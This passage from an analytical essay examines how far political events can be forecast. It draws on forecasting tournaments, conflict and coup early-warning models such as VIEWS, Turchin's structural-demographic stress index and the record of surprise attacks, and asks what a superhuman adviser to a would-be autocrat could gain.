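The forecasters were also not doing their best. They spent about a minute on each country and had to give their probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. Many also misjudged how risk accumulates. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a border changing in the next 5 years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give 19% for 10 years and 41% for 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range forecasts than this rule implies, though the proliferation specialists came closest to it. Averaging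 several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, which suggests that many individual errors were random and cancelled out. Arithmetic and averaging would therefore have removed some of the uncertainty.

It is still unclear how much better a superhuman forecaster could have done. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' proliferation forecasts: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, whether allies could reassure it, and whether threats or rewards could make it stop. If they are right, the specialists were mostly good at knowing which few facts mattered. A machine could learn those facts too, but weighing thousands more might not make its forecasts much better.

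### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and progress in AI, so the tournament tests forecasting over about three years more than it tests political forecasting.

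The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the current trend will continue. The institute found weak evidence that the median of everyone's forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

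The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. When something did change fast, the forecasters tended to miss it. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

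The tournament gives some support to the second premise, because people who had excelled at forecasting months ahead had no visible advantage over specialists when forecasting years ahead. It is unclear how far this result applies to politics, because forecasters who fail to predict an AI breakthrough in mathematics may still be good at judging whether a coalition will last.

The institute had also hoped that forecasters' short-range accuracy would show whose long-range warnings to trust. But accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about catastrophes by 2100, so it did not favour any particular view of the distant future.

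### Why politics has no single prediction horizon

Ordinary participants in the Good Judgment Project did little better than guesswork when forecasting a year ahead, yet the people Tetlock asked in 1997 beat base rates on questions about borders over periods of up to 25 years. The researchers asked about different things, so these results don't show that people in 1997 could see further ahead.

The effect is easy to reproduce with two invented sets of questions. Both sets cover a hundred imaginary countries, each with two main parties, Red and Blue. The first set asks whether Red will lead the opinion polls in each country on a certain date. The second asks whether each country will have a parliamentary or a presidential system on that date. Red leads in half of the countries today, and half of them are parliamentary. These proportions stay the same, so a forecaster who uses only the base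 rate says 50% every time and scores 0.25 on both sets.

A better forecaster looks up the present situation in each country and how long such situations usually last. She finds that a party leading the polls today has a 65% chance of leading in a year, but only a 50% chance in 5 years or in 25. A system of government has a 99% chance of being the same in a year, 96% in 5 years and 85% in 25. If she gives an outcome the probability p and is well calibrated, her expected Brier score is

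p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which gives these results:

| Questions | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the polls | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| System of government | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

Her forecasting horizon is somewhere between one and five years for the polls and well beyond 25 years for systems of government, although her intelligence, her method and the quality of her information are the same in both cases.

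Changing the proportions of the two sets can produce almost any curve. With nine poll questions for every question about the system of government, the forecaster scores 0.229 at 5 years and seems barely able to beat the base rate. With the proportions reversed, she scores 0.060 and seems excellent. Real tournaments also mix fast and slow subjects, and nobody knows what mixture would be fair, because there is no list of all possible political questions to sample from. Tetlock and colleagues propose letting sceptics and optimists take turns choosing questions they expect the other side to get wrong, which would at least make the biases pull in opposite directions.

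How far ahead people can forecast also depends on the benchmark. The forecaster in the example only checks what is true today and how long it tends to last, so she has no advantage at any range over a rival who applies that rule mechanically, even on systems of government. It therefore matters that the nuclear specialists beat a rule predicting no change at 10 and 25 years, and that individuals in the persuasion tournament did not.

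Researchers have scored very few long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser searched for old ones and found that most were too vague to check, gave no probabilities and had no simple benchmark for comparison. In 1964, for instance, some forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without saying what would count as one. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, but its results were hard to use. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that three space-communication stations would have in 1985. The evaluators marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972.

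A would-be autocrat's plans involve some things that change quickly and others that change slowly. Predicting which general will command the capital's garrison in three years may be as hard as predicting the polls, while the president's legal power to appoint that general may last for decades. A forecaster in a fair tournament has to answer a representative sample of questions, but the autocrat can choose a plan that depends mostly on things his adviser can predict. However, carrying out the plan may disrupt things that have been stable for a long time.

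## Machine-learning warnings of civil conflict and coups

The questions that tournament organisers choose can make forecasters look good or bad. Statistical early-warning systems avoid most of this problem by forecasting the same kind of event, such as the start of a civil war, for every country at regular intervals. They can also use far more data than a volunteer could read. If political foresight depended mainly on processing more information, these systems should do very well.

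### The Task Force model and its decay

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the American government, built the best-known early forecasting system. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its model in 2010 as *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. The model was designed to identify, two years ahead, countries that would suffer a civil war, a collapse of democracy or a similar crisis. It used only four facts about each country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. It classified more than 80% of cases correctly. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were especially at risk.

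In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Bowlsby and colleagues tested the model on later years. Its accuracy varied a good deal over time. It was best between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it, and relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings that began in 2010 explain only part of the decline. They broke out in autocracies, which the model had rated as fairly safe. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in other models of unrest and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

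This is roughly what Heninger and Johnson meant by non-stationary chaos, in which even the statistics of a system shift unpredictably, although the causes of instability could shift without chaos. The decay doesn't show that the later crises were unforeseeable, because a new model fitted to recent years might have caught them. But the world has only a handful of such crises a year, so a forecaster who relies on statistics needs many years to notice that the pattern has changed and to learn the new one. Anyone who forecasts over decades, for example with structural-demographic theory, faces the same difficulty.

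### What 80% accuracy means for rare events

Suppose that a country has a 1% chance of a civil war starting in any given year. A warning system raises the alarm before 80% of the outbreaks (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 80% of the years without one (its specificity). Over 10,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | War starts | No war starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
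| No alarm | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, or about 4%, are true. To make half the alarms true without missing more wars, the system would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

Goldstone and colleagues developed their model on a sample that matched each country in crisis with three stable ones. For every 100 crises and 300 quiet cases in such a sample, a system with 80% sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true alarms and 60 false ones, so 57% of its alarms would be true. Crises are much rarer in the real world, so 80% accuracy is much less useful there than it sounds, because a smaller share of the alarms would be true.

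The alarms are still informative. A country with an alarm has a 3.9% chance of war, about 15 times the chance in a country without one. But always forecasting 1% gives a Brier score of 0.0099, and using the alarms would improve it only to 0.0097.

Whether a ruler should act on an alarm that is right 4% of the time depends on the consequences of acting. He could make good use of a system this accurate to decide which garrisons to inspect. If he arrested every officer it pointed to, he would arrest about 25 loyal officers for each plotter, and the arrests might turn some of the loyal ones against him. These figures don't show whether someone with better information could have avoided the false alarms.

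### How VIEWS makes a forecast

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, uses many more facts. The British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts in their planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026).

VIEWS uses data on deadly clashes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which searches news reports and other sources and records the date, the place and its best estimate of the number killed. VIEWS adds up the deaths each month in each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also in each square of a grid, with sides of about 55 kilometres near the equator. It combines these counts with about a hundred other measures, including the history of violence nearby, political institutions, the economy, population and climate.

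A program then learns from past cases how the facts in one month relate to deaths in later months. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built on VIEWS data. It has a separate model for forecasting each month from three to fourteen months ahead. For every square, a classifier estimates the chance that anyone will die in the fighting. A regression model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die if anyone does. The system combines the two estimates into a list of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of any deaths is 4%, then 40 of the tolls come from the regression model and the other 960 are zeros. If 3 of the 40 exceed 100, the forecast gives a 0.3% chance of more than 100 deaths.

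A single best guess would be much less useful, because it would almost always be zero. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that 87% of monthly country records and 99% of monthly grid records show no deaths. A government planning for refugees wants to know about a small chance of catastrophe even when peace is the most likely outcome.

VIEWS forecasts up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that its forecasts correctly included seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Because wars tend to continue, these results are hard to judge without knowing how many countries the previous year's list would have got right, which PRIO doesn't report. The forecasts can also change quickly. Late in 2025, the number of deaths that VIEWS projected for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month.

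### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

PRIO has tested simple rules against elaborate models in public contests. In the first, which covered fighting in Africa, teams forecast how the number of deaths would change. A rule that always predicted no change beat most of the teams by common measures. Hegre and colleagues then organised a second contest, in which 13 teams entered 24 models. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in conflicts involving at least one government for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Because one year contains few new wars, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available shortly before that year began.

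The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. For every number x, the scorer takes the forecast probability that deaths will be no higher than x, which is written F(x). The scorer compares it with the truth, which is 1 if the actual number y was no higher than x and 0 if it was higher. Adding up the squared differences gives

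CRPS = Σ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])²

where the sum runs over every whole number x from zero up. Lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of exactly 100. If nobody dies, her probability of at most x deaths is off by 0.1 for each x from 0 to 99. Squaring and adding these errors gives a score of 100 × 0.01, or 1. If 100 people die, each error is 0.9 and she scores 100 × 0.81, or 81. A forecaster who is certain of peace scores 0 if nobody dies and 100 if 100 people die. If the chance of violence really is 10%, the first forecaster will average 9 and the second 10, so knowing the risk exactly lowers the score by only a tenth.

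The organisers compared the entries with several simple rules. Their strongest rule for countries treated the death tolls of the past 12 months as 12 equally likely forecasts for each month to come. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, list the average scores for whole countries from 2018 to 2023, including these:

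| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, the best entry | 44.86 |
| Randahl and Vegelius's Markov model | 45.90 |
| The country's own past 12 months | 49.36 |
| Random months from any country over 20 years | 56.17 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 |
| Last known month repeated | 158.16 |

ShapeFinder searches past data for runs of monthly death tolls shaped like a country's recent ones, and averages what came next. It beat the 12-month rule by about 9%. Randahl and Vegelius's model sorts countries into peace, escalation, war and de-escalation, and simulates how they move between these states. Of the 16 entries in the full list, six beat the 12-month rule and another six did worse than predicting no deaths anywhere, including one that scored over 44 million.

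These results come from years that had already happened. The rules kept later data out of the models, but the teams knew how those years had turned out and could choose their settings accordingly. One team chose how much of each country's history to use by finding what scored best in the test years. The forecasts for 2024–25 were a stricter test. In February 2025, PRIO reported that its own benchmark based on recent conflict history was leading for both countries and grid squares. Randahl and Vegelius's model and a Bayesian model by Patrick Brandt, which had scored 132 in the test years, were close behind for countries.

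Those were interim standings, and the ranking could easily have changed because a few wars dominate the score. According to the data in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a newer forecasting model, more than 57,000 people died in the fighting in Ukraine alone between August 2024 and July 2025. Hegre and colleagues planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025. PRIO's account of the finished contest lists papers on the models, a joint article and an online leaderboard, but no such evaluation. Mittermaier and colleagues say their system finished first among the entries for grid squares, which doesn't show whether it beat the benchmark.

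The interim results resemble those of the persuasion tournament, where most people failed to beat a rule of no change. But they support the first premise of the ceiling argument less than they seem to. The 12-month rule uses each country's own recent history, so it is more than a bare base rate, and in the test years it beat a forecast drawn from the whole world's history by about 12%. Nobody knows what the best possible score was either, so we can't infer that a superhuman forecaster would do little better than the entries.

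Small differences in score can also reflect larger differences in skill. For grid squares in 2018, Mittermaier and colleagues' main model scored 0.130, while predicting no deaths anywhere scored 0.144. In 2022, a much bloodier year, the scores were 1.127 and 1.137. Nearly all squares are peaceful, and nearly any forecast does well on them. Mittermaier and colleagues concluded from a simulation with artificial forecasts that such narrow gaps probably reflect sizeable improvements in places with fighting. Their model was better at predicting where people would die than when.

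### Outbreaks where there has been no recent violence

Most forecasting systems succeed because countries with recent fighting are likely to have more. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, addresses the harder task of predicting when a country that has been at peace for years will fall into conflict. Such a country starts with a very low risk, and its history of violence, usually the best predictor, does not help predict when the peace will end.

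In an imaginary world of 100 countries, 20 have had recent violence and face a 30% risk of a new outbreak this year, while the other 80 face a 1% risk. On average there will be 6.8 outbreaks, 6 of them in the 20 countries with recent violence. A rule that flags only those 20 has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%, better than the warning system in the earlier example. But it misses every outbreak in the other 80 countries, which are the outbreaks people would not already expect.

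Mueller and Rauh tried to do better by using a program to sort the words of more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then predicting conflict from the changing share of each topic in a country's coverage. This gave useful warnings even for countries that had been peaceful. At least some of the uncertainty about these hard cases was therefore reducible, because newspapers contained clues that the usual indicators left out. The warnings were far from reliable, but Mueller and Rauh argue that prevention can still be worthwhile when it costs little compared with a war, even if most of the alarms are false.

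In 2018 a square of Cameroon near the Nigerian border suffered a significant number of deaths after Mittermaier and colleagues' model had given it less than a 1% chance of having any. The model had no access to what the armed groups across the border were planning, though perhaps nobody could have predicted the deaths. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of conflict comes from missing data of this kind, such as the motives of key actors.

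The cases that are hardest to predict may be the ones that matter most to a would-be autocrat. A forecast that fighting may continue is of little use to a leader who is already facing a rebellion. A leader who is dismantling the courts in a country that has been peaceful for fifty years would want to know whether people will take up arms, but the statistical record is least useful for predicting that.

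### How wars escalate

Predicting that a war will start is also easier than predicting how bad it will get. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how battle deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008, dividing each year's deaths by the previous year's.

Clauset and colleagues had 1,415 of these ratios for civil wars. In 44% of cases the number of deaths didn't change, partly because the data for some wars spread a total evenly over several years. Among the rest, a war was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier as to become less deadly by the same factor. Changes this large were rare, but far more common than a bell curve would predict. On a rough reading of the curve the researchers fitted, two or three civil-war years in a hundred were followed by a more than tenfold rise in deaths.

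A few jumps are enough to turn a minor insurgency into a catastrophe. The median civil war in the data killed 684 people in battle, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million from 1946 onwards. Very large civil wars tended to calm down somewhat, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states. They used the ratios to estimate the final size of several civil wars still going on in 2008, and the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

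That is strong evidence that deaths so far are a poor guide to deaths to come, but not that the uncertainty is irreducible, because Clauset and colleagues deliberately left out everything else about the wars, including their causes, each side's strategy and the weapons available. In Afghanistan, deaths fell from around 30,000 a year to around 5,000 after Soviet troops left. The fall looks sudden in a list of death tolls, but the withdrawal was public knowledge in 1988, although many people misjudged what would happen next. Clauset and colleagues say that narrower forecasts will require a better account of the factors specific to each conflict.

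### Why more indicators may not help

Standard political and economic indicators have so far added surprisingly little to conflict forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a neural network called HydraNet that learns only from where and when past violence happened. On the paper's main measure, HydraNet outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three kinds of violence tested, even though VIEWS also used a large set of political, geographical and other data. ShapeFinder, which had the best score for the test years of the VIEWS challenge, also uses only data on past deaths.

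Adding indicators can make a forecast worse. A program with a hundred facts about each country but only a few dozen outbreaks of war to learn from will find accidental patterns, such as wars starting in countries with a certain rainfall and level of school enrolment, and apply them to countries where they don't hold. Mittermaier and colleagues saw a strong tendency towards this kind of overfitting in some versions of their models and had to penalise it.

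Poor data explain much of the failure. Infant mortality barely changes from one month to the next, so it can help show which countries are at risk but not when conflict will break out. Many governments publish economic figures late, and some falsify them. Many countries have no monthly or local figures at all. The weakness of the usual indicators therefore shows mainly that national statistics are a poor guide to when a war will start. Better-informed observers might still be able to predict one.

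A more intelligent machine would still be limited by the information in the same data. If infant mortality carries no information about next month, the machine could not use it to predict what will happen then. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), a paper on a version of ShapeFinder, uses a six-month forecasting period and suggests that 12 months probably exceeds the theoretical limit for reliable forecasts. That limit applies to a method that uses only past deaths. With a wider range of data, Mittermaier and colleagues slightly beat their benchmarks up to about a year ahead in the test years.

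### Forecasting coups

Coup forecasters work in much the same way. CoupCast, a project of the One Earth Future foundation, published a monthly risk for each country based on factors such as regime type, the leader's time in office and past coups. *Political Fragility: Coups d'État and Their Drivers* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Aliona Cebotari and colleagues, used machine learning to look for combinations of pressures, including low growth, high inflation and armed conflict. The paper reports that the model, which was not trained on the coups of 2020–23, gave a high probability to most of them, including those in the Sahel. That is impressive, but researchers who already know which coups happened may unintentionally favour a model that fits them.

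Coup attempts are also so rare that even a "high probability" of one can still be low in absolute terms. Suppose that 4 of 160 countries have a coup attempt in a given year, and that 3 of the 4 are among the 32 countries a model rates as riskiest. The model has done well, since a country on the list has a 9% chance of an attempt, compared with less than 1% for a country off it. But 29 of the 32 governments on the list will get through the year without an attempt, and nobody could tell from the list when an attempt would happen, which officers would be involved, or whether it would succeed.

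A plotter already knows the date of his coup and which officers are involved, so he would learn little from a forecast of this kind beyond whether conditions in his country resemble those in which others have tried. A president who wants to stay in power would gain more from learning what his officers are planning, and he has sources that no academic model can use, such as his army's telephone calls. It is less clear how well a machine could learn to interpret them. There have been only about 500 coup attempts since 1950, and hardly any of the plotters' private messages are available as training data. To recognise a conspiracy, the adviser would have to rely on its general knowledge of how people conspire, or on the plotters being careless.

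## Long-range structural forecasts of instability

Statistical models of civil wars and coups seldom forecast more than three years ahead. Cliodynamics, the attempt to explain history with mathematical models tested against data, covers decades and centuries. In 2010 the ecologist Peter Turchin, who had named the field in 2003, made its best-known forecast, that unrest would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. Unrest did grow, and if Turchin's model really predicted this, the prediction horizon for at least one kind of political event is as long as a decade. But the forecast needed only a short formula and public statistics, so its success would not show that long-range forecasting takes great intelligence.

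### Wages, elites and the state

Turchin based his forecast on structural-demographic theory. Jack Goldstone, later the lead author of the Task Force model, set it out in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions. The theory separates the pressures that build up over decades and make a society unstable from the triggers that set off violence. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, their review of the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) concede that triggers may be impossible to predict, and claim to forecast only the pressures.

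When workers are plentiful and wages lag behind the rest of the economy, employers and landowners keep more of what the country produces. Some of them become rich enough to want high office for themselves or their children. The number of such positions grows only about as fast as the population, so a growing number of ambitious people can't get the careers they expected. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Some of these people turn against the government and find followers among workers whose living standards have fallen behind. If the government is also deep in debt and widely distrusted, it is less able to buy off or suppress its opponents.

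Turchin describes the growth of the elite with the equation

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

Here e is the elite's share of the population, and w is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per head. When w equals w₀, as many people leave the elite as join it. The constant μ₀ sets how fast e changes.

In this equation, the elite keeps growing as long as wages stay below w₀, even if they have stopped falling. This delay makes a ten-year forecast conceivable without predicting any new event, because the pressures already building take a long time to reverse. A large number of young adults is also a source of unrest in the theory, and their number is even easier to forecast, since everyone who will be in their twenties in ten years has already been born.

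### The political stress index

Turchin's political stress index, written Ψ, is the product of three pressures:

Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential measures how ready ordinary people are to revolt. It equals 1/w, multiplied by the share of the population living in cities and by the share aged 20 to 29.

Elite mobilisation potential is (1/ε) × (e/s), where ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per head and s is the number of government employees per person. The first part rises when the elite's incomes fall, and the second when more of them compete for each government post. Turchin assumes that the elite divides whatever the workers don't receive, so if λ is the share of the population in the labour force,

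ε = (1 − λw)/e

State fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

Consider an imaginary country where half the population works and the relative wage is 1. Workers receive half of the national income, and an elite of 1% of the population divides the other half. A generation later, the figures have changed as follows, while everything else in the index has stayed the same:

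| Quantity | Before | After | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage | 1.0 | 0.8 | × 1.25 |
| Elite share of population | 1% | 1.3% | × 1.30 |
| Elite income, as a multiple of GDP per head | 50 | 46 | × 1.08 |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 50% | 80% | × 1.60 |
| Share who distrust the government | 40% | 60% | × 1.50 |

The elite now takes 60% of national income instead of 50%, but has so many more members that each is slightly worse off relative to the average citizen. Mass mobilisation potential has risen by 25%, elite mobilisation potential by 41% and fiscal distress by 140%. These increases average 69%, but the index is 4.2 times as high as before because it multiplies the three pressures together. If the government had cut its debt to 25% of GDP, the index would have risen by only 32%.

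The pressures are multiplied because they are thought to reinforce one another, so that poor people without leaders, or leaders without followers, pose little threat to a solvent state. That is plausible, but the formula would give a dictatorship with no debt a score of zero, however much its people hated it. Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the seven factors in the full index were 10% too high, the result would be nearly twice what it should be.

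For the United States, Turchin took wages, debt, trust and the population figures from published statistics. He calculated the elite's size and income from wages, using the two equations above and constants estimated from data, rather than counting the elite directly. Two of the three pressures therefore depend on the same wage figures, so a rise in both is weaker evidence for his model.

### The forecast for 2010 to 2020

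In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists to forecast the coming decade. Turchin (2020) recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that his model's results for the United States scared him, so he sent in a pessimistic forecast. *Nature* printed his short letter, in which he wrote that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. He published the model's details three years later.

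Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database that counts anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent gatherings of more than 100) by country and year. Their figures ran to 2018. Demonstrations and riots became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010 in both the United States and Britain, and also rose sharply in France, Italy and Spain.

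This forecast went against the trend. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and in 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker published a well-known book arguing that violence was in long-term decline. Someone who predicted either no change or a continued decline would have missed the rise. Most people in the persuasion tournament failed to beat those two simple rules.

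On the other hand, unrest had fallen so low by 2010 that it had little room to fall further. A forecaster who knew nothing of structural-demographic theory and merely expected unrest to return to its long-run average would also have predicted a rise. So would anyone who noticed that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev mention this fifty-year cycle, which is not part of the theory, but left it out of their model, partly because it led to the same forecast. For that reason, we can't tell from the forecast's success which of the two explanations is right.

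The European evidence is weaker than the American. Korotayev and others published the British model only in 2017. Turchin and Korotayev had no complete model for France, Italy or Spain, so the rise in those countries fits what Turchin wrote in *Nature* but can't test a calculated forecast.

Turchin and Korotayev counted demonstrations and riots because revolutions and major government crises are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. In the United States, riots dominated in the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. An increase in peaceful marches only modestly supports a theory about revolutions and civil wars. To check the database, they compared its American riots with those in another collection and found similar broad trends, but the comparison stopped in 2010, just before the rise they wanted to measure.

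### A numerical test

The 2010 forecast had not specified how much unrest would count as growing instability. Flat or declining unrest over the decade would clearly have contradicted it, but almost any increase could have been called a success. In January 2017, after several people challenged him to be more precise, Turchin gave two thresholds in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He expected more than 100 fatal incidents of political violence in five years, and more than 5 deaths per million people over the same period. He wrote that if violence did not exceed these levels by 2025, the theory was wrong.

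This was a much better test, and few theorists of history have risked a similar one. The figures came from a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events that Turchin had built for *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012).

Nine years later, Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, declared success because the latest five-year period had "just exceeded 100 events". He did not say whether deaths had passed the second threshold. That threshold, 5 deaths per million, is about 1,700 deaths in a country of about 335 million people, so 100 events would have to kill 17 people each, on average, to reach it.

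Even the first threshold is easier to reach than it seems. Turchin reports that individuals acting alone carried out most of the recent attacks. In 2017 a reader of his blog, Mike Alexander, estimated from a separate list of mass shootings that rampages already accounted for about 70 events every five years. If he was right, the count was more than two-thirds of the way to the threshold when Turchin set it. The threshold is also not adjusted for population, which has roughly tripled since the violent years around 1920. Modern surgery makes the threshold harder to reach, because it saves many victims who would have died a century ago, so fewer attacks qualify as events. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* puts the present level far below that of America's worst periods, but finds a resemblance to how those periods began.

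### Disputes over the evidence

Turchin and Korotayev reply to doubts about a single forecast by listing about twenty past crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Goldstone built the theory largely on the English Civil War, and most of the later studies used data he had not seen. Geologists and astronomers also test theories by predicting facts about the past that nobody has yet looked up.

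But nearly all of these cases are crises. They may show that stress was high before each one, but a forecaster also needs to know how often high stress passes without a crisis. A few researchers have begun to study such cases, including Britain after 1832, where reform seems to have prevented a revolution. Turchin and Korotayev also admit that the recent cases are not independent, because the modern world is so interconnected. The five Western countries had all just been through the same financial crisis, so their increases in unrest may count as little more than one piece of evidence.

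In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed 127 works, 44 of them written or co-written by Turchin. Structural-demographic theory was the main subject of 35, but only two of these set out to test it. One was Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment. The other, by Georgescu in 2023, examined industrialised societies and found conditions that limit how well the theory applies outside the farming societies for which Goldstone developed it. Sixteen more applied the theory to particular cases, and most of those reported a good fit without saying what would have counted as a poor one.

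Researchers have a good deal of freedom in choosing indicators. Turchin (2025) reports in *The Structural-Demographic State of America II* that the real median wage in the United States stagnated until the late 1990s and then rose by 25% by 2024. An index that used real wages would count this as falling pressure. Turchin's index uses wages relative to GDP per head, so if GDP per head had risen by 50% while wages rose by 25%, it would show mass mobilisation potential increasing by a fifth. He uses relative wages because the theory depends on how workers and elites divide the national income. He has also found several indicators for many of the quantities he studies, and thinks that together they establish the trends. Agreement among the indicators is reassuring, but when they disagree, a researcher who knows how history turned out can easily prefer the one that fits. Stachowiak and Pasek,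 who calculated the index for Poland, also questioned the mathematical form of its elite component.

Findings about older history depend on how researchers fill gaps in the record. Much work in cliodynamics draws on Seshat, a database of past societies that Turchin helped to found. In 2019 several of its builders reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the team had recorded the gaps as absence of belief. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the journal published a retraction in 2021. The dispute concerned religion, and the American stress index does not use Seshat, but some structural-demographic studies of past crises do, so they depend on similar decisions about missing data.

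Turchin's team is now building models for twelve more countries and plans to publish forecasts for the coming decades. These could be a far better test than the original letter, particularly if some of the models predict calm. Cincotta (2021) describes an earlier structural forecast that could have erred by predicting too much democracy or too little. In 2007 he and a colleague at America's National Intelligence Council used population projections to forecast where high levels of democracy would appear or disappear between 2010 and 2020. He judged the forecasts surprisingly good overall, but they predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy was mostly in retreat.

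### What a planner could do with such a forecast

Even if the theory is right, it gives a would-be autocrat only a rough idea of when conditions will favour him. Turchin and Korotayev stress that the 2010 forecast was about a whole decade, not any particular year. They also report that periods of unrest typically last 10 to 15 years, which is about as long as many politicians hold top office. No one could have used the index in 2010 to predict that a policeman in Minneapolis would kill George Floyd in May 2020, or that protests would follow across the country.

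Structural forecasts are even less useful for predicting who will win. In *Welcome To The ‘Turbulent Twenties’*, Goldstone and Turchin recall that Goldstone had argued decades earlier that America would probably get a populist, America-first leader in the twenty-first century. That was an impressive guess about the kind of person who might benefit, but it would not have helped an adviser choose among the people who fit the description. Crises also unfold in very different ways. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a 2026 study by Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, who compared 168 historical crises, found that their consequences were largely unrelated to one another, and concluded that there is no typical crisis. An unstable decade may therefore ruin a would-be autocrat who has waited for one.

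People often compare structural forecasts to climate forecasts, and daily politics to weather. A climatologist can say that the 2040s will be hotter than the 2020s without knowing whether it will rain on a given afternoon. Turchin similarly argues that populations can follow regular patterns even though nobody can predict what each person will do.

The comparison with climate forecasting fails in several ways. Climatologists understand the physics and have daily records from thousands of weather stations, while structural-demographic theorists have a few dozen crises and disagree about how to measure them. A decade has so many days that a few unusual ones hardly affect its average temperature, but deaths from political violence don't average out. Turchin notes that one attack, such as the Oklahoma City bombing, can produce a spike. A storm also leaves the climate much as it was, whereas a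 revolution can cancel the national debt and drive the old elite abroad, which changes the conditions the forecast relied on.

A superhuman adviser might improve the model, but with so few past crises to learn from, it would struggle to tell a better formula from one that fit by chance. It would also gain little advantage over its rivals, who can look up the same data on wages and debts. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that the best long-range forecast is a simple rule anyone can use. The rule would be most useful to a leader already in office who can wait, and it can't help officers planning a coup choose which night to act.

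## Surprise attacks and failed intelligence warnings

Structural forecasters work from published figures. Intelligence services also have intercepted messages, informers and satellite photographs, and they have a strong motive to use them well, since a missed warning can lead to thousands of deaths. Yet surprise attacks have repeatedly succeeded. If even secret information can't prevent surprise, politics may be unpredictable even a few days ahead, which would support the first premise of the ceiling argument far more strongly than the forecasting tournaments do.

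States appear to have a very poor record of anticipating surprise attacks. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), an article by the military historian Azar Gat for the Israeli security institute INSS, counts 13 attempts to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 succeeded, and Gat believes the list is complete.

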